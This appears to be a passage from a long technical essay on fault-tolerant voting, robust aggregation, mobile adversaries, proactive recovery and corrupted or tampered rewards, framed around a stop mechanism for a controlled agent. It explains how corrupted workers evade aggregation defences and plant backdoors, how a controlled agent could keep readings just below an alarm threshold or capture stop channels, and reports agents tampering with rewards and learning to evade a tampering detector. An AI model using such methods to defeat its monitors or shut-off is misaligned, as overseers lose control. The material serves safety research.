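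The attack also works against Krum because false updates can be as close to honest ones as honest ones are to each other. Suppose the model has *d* parameters and the honest errors are independent. The squared distance is then about 2*d*σ² between two honest updates and about (1 + *z*²)*d*σ² between an honest update and a false one. These are equal when *z* is 1. The false updates are also identical to one another. With 51 workers, ten of them corrupted, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest update scores about 78*d*σ² and a false one only about 60*d*σ², so Krum picks a false one.

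Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They divided the training among 51 workers, corrupted about a fifth of them, and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model classified 59.6% of the test pictures correctly. The table shows how much accuracy the model lost under each rule and roughly how much remained.

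| How the server combined updates | Share of accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the attack. When a fifth of the workers shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Averaging still isn't a good defence, because the attacker could make one worker send an enormous update instead.

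Errors no larger than the variation among honest workers do this much damage, probably because honest errors vary from round to round and largely cancel out, while the corrupted workers push in the same direction every time. The defences tested all examined each round separately, so they could not detect this pattern.

In another experiment, the attackers planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the model give their chosen answer whenever a picture had a bright square in one corner. With 24% of workers corrupted and the trimmed mean as the defence, the CIFAR10 model put 81% of marked pictures in the attackers' chosen class, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 59.6% to 55.6%. On a simpler task, recognising handwritten digits, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Checking accuracy alone would probably not have revealed the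 attack.

These were small models, and the workers' data all came from the same distribution. Baruch and colleagues' claim to evade every existing defence covers only those that existed in 2019. A 2022 survey, *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, described the field as an "arms race" in which new attacks soon defeat existing defences, and vice versa. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence about later defences, especially any that compare one round with the next. But later defences still have to allow for variation in what honest workers send, and an attacker can hide a small error within that variation.

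### Alarms that trip at a set level

A small error can matter a lot when the system acts only above a fixed limit. Suppose seven thermometers feed an alarm that sounds when their median exceeds 150 degrees, and honest thermometers are accurate to within 3 degrees. Three corrupted thermometers always report 149. The median can't exceed 150 until all four honest readings do, and the lowest of them may be 3 degrees too low, so the true temperature can reach 153 before the alarm is certain to sound. The false readings wouldn't look suspicious because they are only slightly below the lowest honest one. A controlled agent that can also regulate the temperature could keep it between 150 and 153 indefinitely.

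The designer can lower the limit to 147, so that the alarm always sounds by the time the true temperature passes 150. But the corrupted thermometers can then report high values, which makes the median equal to the highest honest reading, so the alarm could sound when the true temperature is only slightly above 144.

Marzullo faced the same choice with a pressure valve that must open above a certain limit, and preferred to open it if any point in the combined range exceeds that limit. Because the range contains the true pressure, a corrupted minority can't keep the valve shut when the pressure is too high, but it can open the valve unnecessarily. In the earlier example with four thermometers, the false report raised the top of the range from 102 to 103, which would trigger an alarm set at 102.5 although the true temperature was 101. Marzullo accepted such false alarms because an explosion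 would be worse. That is reasonable for a valve, but repeated false alarms may lead an operator to raise an alarm's limit or switch it off, which would let the attacker suppress real alarms as well.

Attack detectors also have thresholds, and an attacker can stay below them. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) calculates which errors an attacker can introduce without triggering a given detector, and how long a system can remain under such an attack before it may become unsafe. The time matters because small errors can add up. If a vehicle calculates its position from its speed, an undetected speed error of 0.1 metres per second puts it 360 metres off after an hour.

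## 1991 to 2024: Adversaries that move between channels or look before they choose

A system that runs for years gives an adversary time to corrupt all of its parts, one after another. The 1999 version of PBFT tolerates at most *f* corrupted replicas over its whole lifetime. With seven replicas, *f* is two, so if an attacker corrupts a different replica each year, the guarantee ends in the third year, even if the attacker no longer controls the first two.

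In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied an adversary that moves through a network like a computer virus. It can control only a limited fraction of the machines in each round, but it can release some and infect others, so every machine may be infected at some point. They showed that computations can still be made reliable with a polynomial amount of extra work. Their model assumes that defenders detect infected machines as fast as the adversary infects new ones. They thought this reasonable in practice, though it seems less so for an adversary that tries to stay hidden.

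### What a released party still gets wrong

When a mobile adversary leaves a computer, the computer can resume its proper program, but the data in its memory may still be false. In 2016, Bonomi and colleagues worked out how this affects a group of computers that reaches approximate agreement by repeated averaging. The adversary moves between rounds, so a round can begin with *f* corrupted computers and another *f* that the adversary has just left.

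Released parties do not accumulate, because the averaging returns each one's value to the honest range by the end of the round.

The mixed-fault bound, *n* > 3*a* + 2*s* + *b*, then gives the number of parties needed. The *f* corrupted parties can tell different receivers different things, so they count as asymmetric faults. What the released parties add depends on what they know and send:

- A released party that knows it was corrupted can stay silent for one round. This is a benign fault, so *b* = *f* and the bound is *n* > 3*f* + *f* = 4*f*.
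- A released party that doesn't know sends everyone the value the adversary left in its memory. This is a symmetric fault, so *s* = *f* and the bound is *n* > 3*f* + 2*f* = 5*f*.
- The adversary may also leave behind a queue of outgoing messages, with a different value for each receiver. The released party is then a second asymmetric fault, so *a* = 2*f* and the bound is *n* > 6*f*.
- If the adversary can move only along with a message, as some viruses do, a released party has time to compute a sound value before it next sends one. It adds no fault, and the bound remains *n* > 3*f*.

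Suppose there are five parties, A to E, and released parties send everyone the same false value. E is corrupted and D has just been released. A and C hold 0, B holds 1, and D sends 1 to everyone. E sends 0 to A and 1 to B.

A now has three 0s (from A, C and E) and two 1s. It would have received the same values if A, C and E were honest, B corrupted and D just released. All the honest values would then be 0, so A must choose 0. B has three 1s (from B, D and E) and two 0s. It would have received the same values if B, D and E were honest and the other two were not, so B must choose 1. The honest parties' values are as far apart as when they started, and the adversary can repeat this in the next round. Bonomi and colleagues use similar arguments to prove that none of the four bounds can be lowered.

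Researchers gradually found the same four bounds for exact agreement. The first algorithm for parties that know the adversary has released them required *n* > 6*f*, and later work reduced this to *n* > 4*f*.

A single receiver needs fewer channels, because it doesn't have to agree with other receivers. It needs one extra channel for each silent channel and two for each false one, so the bounds become 2*f*, 3*f* and 4*f*. *Optimal Storage under Unsynchronized Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2017) lists the same minimums for clients that read a value stored on several servers. The table shows how many corrupted members a group of seven can tolerate at any one time.

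| What a released party sends | Bound for agreement | Tolerated by seven | Bound for one receiver | Tolerated by seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound value | *n* > 3*f* | 2 | *n* > 2*f* | 3 |
| Nothing | *n* > 4*f* | 1 | *n* > 3*f* | 2 |
| The same false value to everyone | *n* > 5*f* | 1 | *n* > 4*f* | 1 |
| Different false values | *n* > 6*f* | 1 | *n* > 4*f* | 1 |

For a stop machine, the row that applies depends on what each channel stores. A wire stores nothing, so it carries true orders again as soon as the adversary releases it. A monitoring program that keeps a copy of the last order may keep reporting "run" until it checks the console again.

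### Moves in the middle of a vote

These bounds assume that the adversary moves only at the end of a round. The 2017 paper on storage also covers an adversary that can move at any moment, as long as it stays on each server for some minimum time. Reading a stored value takes at least two message delays, one for the request and one for the reply. An adversary that can move faster than that can corrupt several servers in turn during a single read, and each of them may send a false reply.

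Suppose the adversary stays on each server for at least one message delay but may leave before two. Tolerating one corrupted server at a time then takes 7 servers if they can tell when they have been released and 13 if they can't. If the adversary must stay for at least two delays, the numbers fall to 5 and 8. Seven servers that can't tell when they have been released are therefore too few in either case. If the servers' messages can take any length of time, no number of servers is enough.

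Parties may also need to know when they were corrupted. In reliable broadcast, all honest parties must accept the same message from a sender, even if the sender is corrupted. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2023), in *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults*, proved that this is impossible with mobile faults unless the parties get information about their own corruption from outside the protocol. Their solution, for parties that send many messages, relies on an oracle that tells each party when the adversary took control of it and when the adversary left. Such an oracle would be difficult to build, because a corrupted party can't be trusted to keep its own record.

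### Restoring parts on a schedule

All these results assume that a released party can recover its proper program from memory the adversary cannot alter, and that the adversary will leave. A real attacker has no reason to give up a channel it holds, so a designer who wants to limit the number of corrupted channels has to evict the attacker.

In proactive recovery, a system restores each of its parts regularly, even when no one suspects a fault. Castro and Liskov added this to PBFT in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*. They chose a fixed schedule because a corrupted replica can behave properly until the attacker controls enough others to do harm. The resulting system can survive any number of corruptions over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a limited period called the window of vulnerability.

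A recovery begins when a timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory. This program saves the replica's data and restarts the machine with a clean copy of its software. The replica then changes its secret keys, since the attacker may have copied the old ones, and has the other replicas change theirs. Finally, it compares its data with theirs and replaces anything out of date or corrupt. It keeps working during most of this process because it may have been honest, and taking an honest replica out of service could leave the system with more faults than it can tolerate.

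The window lasts 2*T*ₖ + *T*ᵣ, where *T*ₖ is the longest time between key changes and *T*ᵣ is the longest time from a replica's corruption to its recovery. Key changes matter because replicas may combine messages sent up to 2*T*ₖ apart, including some from a replica that has since recovered. In tests with four replicas of a file system, one recovery took 43 seconds with a smaller set of files and 144 seconds with a larger one. With keys changed every 15 seconds, this allowed windows of 4 and 10.5 minutes. Castro and Liskov simulated the secure hardware and the restarts, so the tests show that recovery is fast enough to run frequently but did not check whether an attacker could prevent it.

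### How often is often enough

Suppose an adversary can take one of the seven stop channels every 10 days, and technicians restore one channel every 4 days in rotation, so they restore each channel every 28 days. If the adversary takes channels on days 0, 10 and 20, it holds three until day 28, when it loses the first. It takes its fourth channel on day 30, so it never holds more than three, and the honest channels keep their majority.

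If the technicians restore one channel every 5 days instead, each channel waits 35 days between restorations. From day 30 to day 35, the adversary can hold all four channels it took on days 0, 10, 20 and 30, and so decide every vote.

If each channel is restored within *R* days, an adversary that takes one every *T* days holds at most *R*/*T* of them at once, rounded up. It therefore never holds a majority of seven channels if *R* is at most 3*T*. This guarantee depends on *T*, which the designer can only estimate. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues note in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* that earlier systems tolerate any number of faults only if recovery is faster than the maximum fault rate assumed at deployment. In the example, an adversary that speeds up from one channel every 10 days to one every 9 can take its fourth on day 27, one day before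 it loses the first, and that day may be enough if it can choose when it needs its majority.

An adversary may well get faster with practice. If recovery reinstalls the same flawed software, the adversary can reuse a method that has already worked. Castro and Liskov suggest giving a replica a new, randomly altered version of its software at each recovery. This version would not withstand an adversary for long, but it only has to last until the next recovery. Sousa and colleagues add repairs on demand. If honest replicas detect or suspect that another replica is corrupted, they can restore it without waiting for its turn.

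Restoration also reduces the safety margin, because a channel offline for repair counts as crashed. With *k* channels offline, a single receiver needs *n* > 2*f* + *k*, so seven channels tolerate only two corrupted ones while another is under repair. For replicas that must act alike, *Proactive Resilience* (Sousa, 2007) gives a minimum of 3*f* + 2*k* + 1, where *f* is the number of faults that may occur between recoveries. By that rule, seven replicas recovering one at a time can stay available with one corrupted replica but not two.

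### The part that does the restoring

Proactive recovery needs components that the adversary cannot corrupt. Castro and Liskov use a secure chip that holds each replica's private key, read-only memory for the recovery program and the other replicas' public keys, and a timer that nobody can change without physical access to the machine. An attacker who controlled the timer could prevent recovery from starting, and one who controlled the stored software could make every recovery reinstall the attacker's version. A stop system needs the same protection against the agent it is meant to stop, which may have more access to the hardware than a remote attacker.

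An attacker who can't change the timer might still slow the recovery down. In *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006) call a system exhaustion-safe if it is certain never to have more faults than its design assumes. If an adversary can corrupt *f* + 1 parts within some limited time, a system with no limit on delays can't guarantee that it will finish its work, or complete a repair, before that happens. They therefore propose dividing the system into a main part, which can run without deadlines and may suffer arbitrary faults, and a separate recovery part with guaranteed timing and stronger security.

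Castro and Liskov's system uses ordinary network connections, so an attacker can lengthen the window of vulnerability by flooding the network. The replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator if one exceeds a set limit. This helps if the administrator can respond before the attacker has taken enough replicas.

Zhao (2008), in *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*, points out that a restart may also fail to remove the attacker. Zhao's system keeps a pool of clean spare computers and regularly moves the service to them, *f* replicas at a time. Technicians or automatic tools can then take as long as they need to clean the old computers, for example by replacing their hard drives. Each move requires 2*f* + 1 replicas to agree, because a single corrupted replica could otherwise block it or choose the wrong targets. But a trusted configuration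 manager controls the spares, so an adversary that corrupted the manager could supply the replacements. The design also assumes that attacks on the spares succeed much less often than attacks on the active replicas.

### Choosing before or after a draw

Restoration limits how many channels an adversary controls. A random draw can also protect a system by keeping the adversary from knowing which channels it needs.

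Suppose a machine has 1,000 channels, 300 of which an adversary has already corrupted, and reads only seven, drawn at random for each vote. A majority of all 1,000 would always be right, because 700 channels are honest. A random committee of seven has a corrupted majority about 12.5% of the time. With 21 members, this risk falls to about 2.5%. Sampling therefore gives up some reliability so that the machine can read far fewer channels.

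An adversary that sees the draw before choosing whom to corrupt can always control the committee with only four corruptions. A larger committee gives little protection, because 300 corruptions are enough to control any committee of up to 599 members.

The result may depend on how long the committee serves. Suppose the adversary already holds 300 channels and needs a day to take another. A committee of seven contains about two corrupted channels on average, so the adversary would typically need two days to take the two more required for a majority. Seeing the membership doesn't help the adversary if the committee votes within a second of the draw, but a committee that serves for a week leaves plenty of time to corrupt it. The draw must also be unpredictable, since an adversary that can read the random-number generator's state could work out future committees.

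### Looking at the data first

Statistical models of corrupted data also differ in what the adversary sees before it chooses. An oblivious adversary may know the analyst's method and the distribution of honest readings, but it has to choose its corruptions before the readings exist. An adaptive adversary sees all the readings and then decides which to replace and with what. Huber's 1964 contamination model describes a weak oblivious adversary.

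*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case in which an adversary is much more powerful if it sees the data first. An analyst flips a fair coin many times and answers "yes" if the number of heads is divisible by 100. With 10,000 flips, the chance of "yes" is about 1%. An oblivious adversary that makes the coin slightly unfair hardly changes that chance. An adaptive adversary that sees 5,037 heads can turn 37 of them into tails and force a "yes". It never has to change more than 50 flips, or 0.5% of the data.

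The analyst can defend against this by subsampling, which means flipping the coin a million times and counting the heads in a random 10,000 of those flips. If the adversary sees all million flips and changes 0.5% of them before the selection, it can move the overall share of heads only from about 50% to 50.5%. It can't control the exact number of heads in the selection, so the chance of "yes" stays at about 1%.

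That test is not useful for estimation. Blanc and colleagues proved that an adversary gains little from adaptivity against a broad class of methods that use data only to estimate averages. As far as they knew, every method proved robust to adversarial data could be put in this form. They conjectured that subsampling would neutralise adaptivity for all other methods too.

### A test that needs more data

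*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) identified a standard problem in which an adaptive adversary forces the analyst to collect more data. Each reading has *d* coordinates with independent, normally distributed errors. The analyst must decide whether the true mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. Without corruption, about √*d*/α² readings are enough, and the analyst can check whether their average is far from zero.

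One false reading can defeat that simple test, even after the analyst removes obvious outliers. The honest errors never cancel out completely, so their sum points in some direction. An adversary that knows this direction can add a false reading of ordinary length that points the same way and makes the sum noticeably longer. An oblivious adversary has to guess the direction, and with many coordinates, its guess will probably be almost at right angles to the true one.

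More robust tests exist, but the difference remains. If the adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the readings, the number needed against an adaptive adversary is, ignoring logarithmic factors, the larger of

√*d*/α² and *d*ε²/α⁴.

When *d* is very large compared with 1/α and 1/ε, an oblivious adversary raises the number of readings needed only to about *d*ε³/α⁴. The adaptive adversary then forces the analyst to collect about 1/ε times as many, or a hundred times as many if ε is 1%. This is true even if the adversary can only add readings.

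This gap is less important than it looks, for two reasons. First, it appears when testing whether the mean is zero but not when estimating the mean, which takes about *d*/α² readings against either adversary and is closer to what an aggregator of sensor readings does. Second, the test that exploits the oblivious adversary's ignorance takes an impractical amount of computation, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that any efficient test needs as many readings against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one. Keeping the data secret may therefore be a weaker defence in practice than the formulas suggest.

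### The equivalence and its price

In 2024, Blanc and Valiant proved the conjecture about subsampling. Take any method that works on *n* readings against an oblivious adversary. If the analyst collects a larger sample of *m* readings and runs the same method on *n* of them chosen at random, it works almost as well against the corresponding adaptive adversary. This holds whether the adversary adds, removes or replaces readings. A sufficient sample size is

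*m* = *O*(*n*⁴(ln *k*)²/δ⁴),

where *k* is the number of values the adversary can turn a given reading into (counting the original), δ is the largest acceptable difference in the probability of any outcome, and *O* hides a constant factor.

The theorem is consistent with the gap in mean testing because it treats two adversaries as equivalent if a polynomial increase in sample size makes up for the difference. In one version of the mean-testing problem, *n* readings suffice against an oblivious adversary, while about *n*^(4/3) are necessary against an adaptive one. If *n* is 1,000, the adaptive case requires about 10,000 readings, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

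Blanc and Valiant give another problem in which the extra data are unavoidable. An analyst inspects random items to estimate how many serial numbers are in use. A sample of 5,000 should contain about 50 repeated numbers if 250,000 are in use, but only about 12 if a million are. An adaptive adversary that can remove 1% of the sample could delete 38 of the repeats and make 250,000 look like a million. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which numbers will repeat, so removing 1% hardly changes the estimate. The analyst needs a sample roughly as large as the number of possible serial numbers against the adaptive adversary, but only about the square root of that number against the oblivious one.

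The formula is also useless if *k* has no limit. Blanc and Valiant report that later work in 2025 found a learning problem with infinitely many possible values that an analyst can solve with a finite sample when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not when an adaptive one does.

### Why seven channels are too few

The committee drawn from 1,000 channels is an example of subsampling. Suppose an adaptive adversary reads all 1,000 reports and falsifies 300 of them before the draw. It wins 12.5% of the votes. An oblivious adversary that falsifies each of seven reports with 30% probability wins 12.6%. Reading the reports doesn't help the adaptive adversary, because it can't predict the draw.

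A machine with only seven channels has no larger pool to draw from. Under the formula, protecting an arbitrary rule that reads seven yes/no reports, with δ set at 0.1, would take about 11 million channels, even if the hidden constant were 1. That figure covers the worst possible rule, and a majority vote needs far fewer, as the pool of 1,000 shows. But a majority vote of all seven channels doesn't need this protection, because the adversary's knowledge makes no difference to it.

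As long as most of the seven channels are honest, a vote among a few drawn channels is less reliable than a vote among all seven. The table shows how often the machine gets the wrong answer if the adversary must choose its channels before the draw.

| Channels read | Wrong with three corrupted | Wrong with four corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 29% | 71% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% |

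Reading a channel at random helps only when four or more channels are corrupted, because it gives the honest minority some chance of being read. If the machine reads one random channel every second and shuts down at the first "stop", four corrupted channels have less than a 0.4% chance of keeping it running for ten draws after the order to stop. However, a single corrupted channel can soon halt the machine for no reason.

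## 2017 to 2026: Learning a true reward from partly corrupted observations

The stop machine receives its reports wherever it happens to be, but a learning agent's actions determine which reports it gets. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The reward reaches it through a sensor, a program or a person, any of which can report a false value.

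Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied the vote-counting argument to this problem. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In another, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Random sensor noise would average out over many readings, but the shower causes the same false reading every time.

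### True reward, observed reward and corruption

The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues' corrupt reward version adds a corruption function *C*, which turns the true reward of a state *s* into the reward the agent observes there:

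observed reward(*s*) = *C*(*s*, true reward(*s*)).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most rooms of the house, *C* leaves the true reward unchanged, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent sees only the rewards that *C* returns, while its designer cares about the true ones. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the world from the start.

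If *C* can be any function, no agent can learn the true reward. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 both in the shower and in the kitchen. In one possible world, the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. In another, these values are swapped. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. In at least one world, it therefore gets no more than half the true reward it could have had.

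The general proof uses the same argument as for the six stop channels. It pairs every world with such a mirror, in which a true reward of *x* becomes 1 − *x* and the corruption function changes to keep the observations the same. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

### Two false states are enough

Everitt and colleagues then limited the corruption by assuming that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in the laboratory, and that at most *q* of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assumed an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common.

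Two corrupt states can make an agent lose almost all the available reward. Suppose ten states show rewards from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state that shows 1.0. If the true reward there is 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1.0, the agent loses 0.9 at every step. With a hundred states showing evenly spaced rewards from 0.01 to 1.0, it can lose 0.99 at every step.

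An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects does no better in the worst case. Once it has visited every state, it will normally still prefer one of them, and that state may be one of the two corrupt ones. It can suspect the state that shows 1.0, but nothing it observes can confirm that the state is corrupt.

Choosing at random among states with high observed rewards reduces the damage, much as a random committee does when the adversary must choose first. In the ten-state example, an agent that picks at random from the five states with observed rewards of at least 0.6 gets an average true reward of 0.62 instead of 0.1. Everitt and colleagues call this quantilisation, and proved that in their easy environments a well-chosen cut-off keeps the average regret below about 6% if at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt. They tested it on a small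 grid with four good squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A standard learning agent got a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while quantilising agents got between 0.67 and 0.77. Individual runs varied a lot because an agent that drew the corrupt square stayed there.

### Observing a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check against when a corrupt state shows too high a reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

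Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1, then the reward of state 2, and a dash means no report.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

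With decoupled feedback, both states report the same pair. At most one state is corrupt, so the pair must be correct. With ordinary feedback, either report might be false, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both reports false.

Two states are enough here only because their reports agree, just as *f* + 1 identical answers settle a vote early. If state 1 reported (0, 1) and state 2 reported (0, 0), the agent would need a third state to decide between the reports.

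The paper's Theorem 19 gives the condition for the general case. An agent that can travel between all the states can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of the following holds:

- the agent can observe that state's reward from a safe state;
- it can observe that reward from more than 2*q* states.

In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote, and the condition is *n* > 2*q*, where *n* is the number of states from which the agent can observe a particular reward. This is the single-receiver bound, *n* > 2*f*, with *q* in place of *f*. In ordinary reinforcement learning *n* = 1, so without safe states the condition holds only if nothing is corrupt.

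Other ways of teaching an agent do better. Everitt and colleagues judge that stories about human values, which an agent might encounter in many states, could plausibly meet the condition. Careful human evaluations given back in the laboratory could too. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's choices reveal only the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, all the evidence about which of two states a person prefers comes from the corrupt state, so the agent stays there and incurs the maximum regret.

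The theorem shows that learning is possible, but its time limit is very long. If *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *D* the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, the limit is 4*DA*^(2*D*)*S*³ steps. With ten states, four actions and *D* equal to 5, that is about 21 billion steps. The agent in the proof moves at random, so an agent that explored sensibly would probably need far fewer.

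### What the theorem takes as given

The designer has to supply *q*, as with *f* in the earlier bounds. The agent can't infer *q* from its observations, because if every state is corrupt in a consistent way, the reports look exactly the same as if no state were corrupt.

The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the observer is. This fits a faulty sensor that works again once the robot leaves the shower, but not a person who wrongly believes that the shower is useful and says so in every room. In that case, every room counts as corrupt. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

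The corruption must stay the same over time as well. If a robot visits five rooms in turn to ask about the shower, an adversary that follows it could falsify all five reports while controlling only one room at a time. The agent must also know which state it is in, or it could count one corrupt state several times. The 2017 paper lists both difficulties as open questions.

The remaining assumption is that the agent maximises true reward rather than observed reward. Suppose three of the five rooms correctly report that the shower is worth 0, while the other two report 1. By visiting all five, the robot can learn which two reports are false. If it maximises true reward, it then stays out of the shower, and the paper proves that such an agent's average regret falls to zero. But a robot that maximises observed reward can use the same knowledge to find the two corrupt rooms and stay there. Theorem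 19 shows only that some behaviour would reveal the truth. It gives no reason to expect that behaviour from an agent that gains from the false reports, and such an agent might also corrupt a third room.

### Agents that can influence the feedback

Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) took up the question in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which divides tampering into two kinds. An agent may change the function that calculates its reward, for example by replacing the manufacturer's software update with its own, or it may change the information that the function receives. Tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent that can tamper and would observe more reward as a result. The paper uses causal diagrams to find designs that give the agent no such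 goal. If a diagram shows no path from the agent's action through the tampering to its reward, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but a path shows only that the incentive may exist.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies agents that learn their reward function from people while trying to maximise it. Such an agent can treat people's feedback as something to optimise, and may be able to manipulate the people who give it. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if its result depends only on the environment and not on what the agent does. It also shows that processes the agent can influence but not rig still allow some manipulation. In the terms of Theorem 19, only an uninfluenceable process leaves the agent no way to profit from changing the reports.

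*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem in practice, using a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent's task is to collect apples, but its reward reaches it through objects in the same world. One such object is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them is the reward the agent reads. Pushing one block falsifies the next reading, while pushing the other falsifies all later readings.

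### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a defence in this world. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It takes one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score. The score covers an action's long-term effects, so the agent only needs to favour actions with high scores.

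Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. If the agent always asks about the action it has just taken, it reads 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks about an independently drawn action and tampers with probability *p*, it reads an average of 1 + 10*p* for working and 10*p* for tampering, so working scores 1 higher for every value of *p*.

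Unlike a majority vote, decoupled approval works even if every state is corrupt, but it requires the corruption in each state to shift the scores of all actions by the same amount. Theorem 19 instead allows any reported reward in a corrupt state but limits how many states are corrupt. Uesato and colleagues think decoupled approval's assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only its own score. In the example, if tampering added 10 only to answers about tampering, those answers would average 10*p*, while answers about working would average 1, so tampering would score higher once *p* exceeded one in ten. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that some protection may remain as long as the agent rarely chooses such actions.

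The table shows results from their main task, in which the agent could open a door to reach a large apple. Where a cell has two figures, each is for a different learning algorithm.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
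| Decoupled approval | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling cut tampering to about the level of the last agent, which had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably moved blocks by accident. The results are averages of only two training runs per agent.

The detector was a neural network that ended the episode when it recognised tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

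A designer can also remove the agent's influence by collecting all the feedback before training starts. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) applies a strong corruption model from robust statistics to people's comparisons of AI outputs. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends such analysis to several agents that learn together, and assumes an attacker can change a fraction ε of the data in any way. Error bounds in this field are typically proportional to ε or √ε, depending on the setting. These are truth-seeking problems in the sense of Theorem 19, since the learner cannot add to the corruption.

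### Automatic checkers that make random mistakes

Developers now train many language models with automatic checkers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's answer with an answer key, or runs code the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The checker is a reward channel, and it can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

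Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect this training. They summarise a checker by

*J* = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

In each round, the model gives several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

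d*p*/d*t* = −η*Jp*²(1 − *p*)²/σ,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, provided that the model sometimes answers correctly to begin with. When *J* is negative, they take over. A checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.3, so in this model it slows learning without changing where it ends.

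In a simple case, *J* changes sign at the majority bound. Suppose the checker reads one of *n* channels at random, *f* of which always give the wrong verdict. Then *J* = 1 − 2*f*/*n*, which is positive exactly when *n* > 2*f*. A single report can easily be false even then, but over many rounds the true reports outnumber the false ones.

Experiments with programming tasks reproduced the change at *J* = 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also describes an experiment in which a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% after training without errors. Reversing half of the rewards, which makes *J* zero, prevented learning. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although *J* was then 0.4, so the formula is not reliable for every model.

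If the error rates are known, the trainer can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the checker as a random channel with separate false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting the false-positive rate from each observed reward and dividing by *J* gives a corrected reward that equals the true reward on average but is very noisy when *J* is small. A second correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by having some rejected answers rechecked. Gupta and Joshi report that this second correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied.

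### Mistakes the learner can bring about

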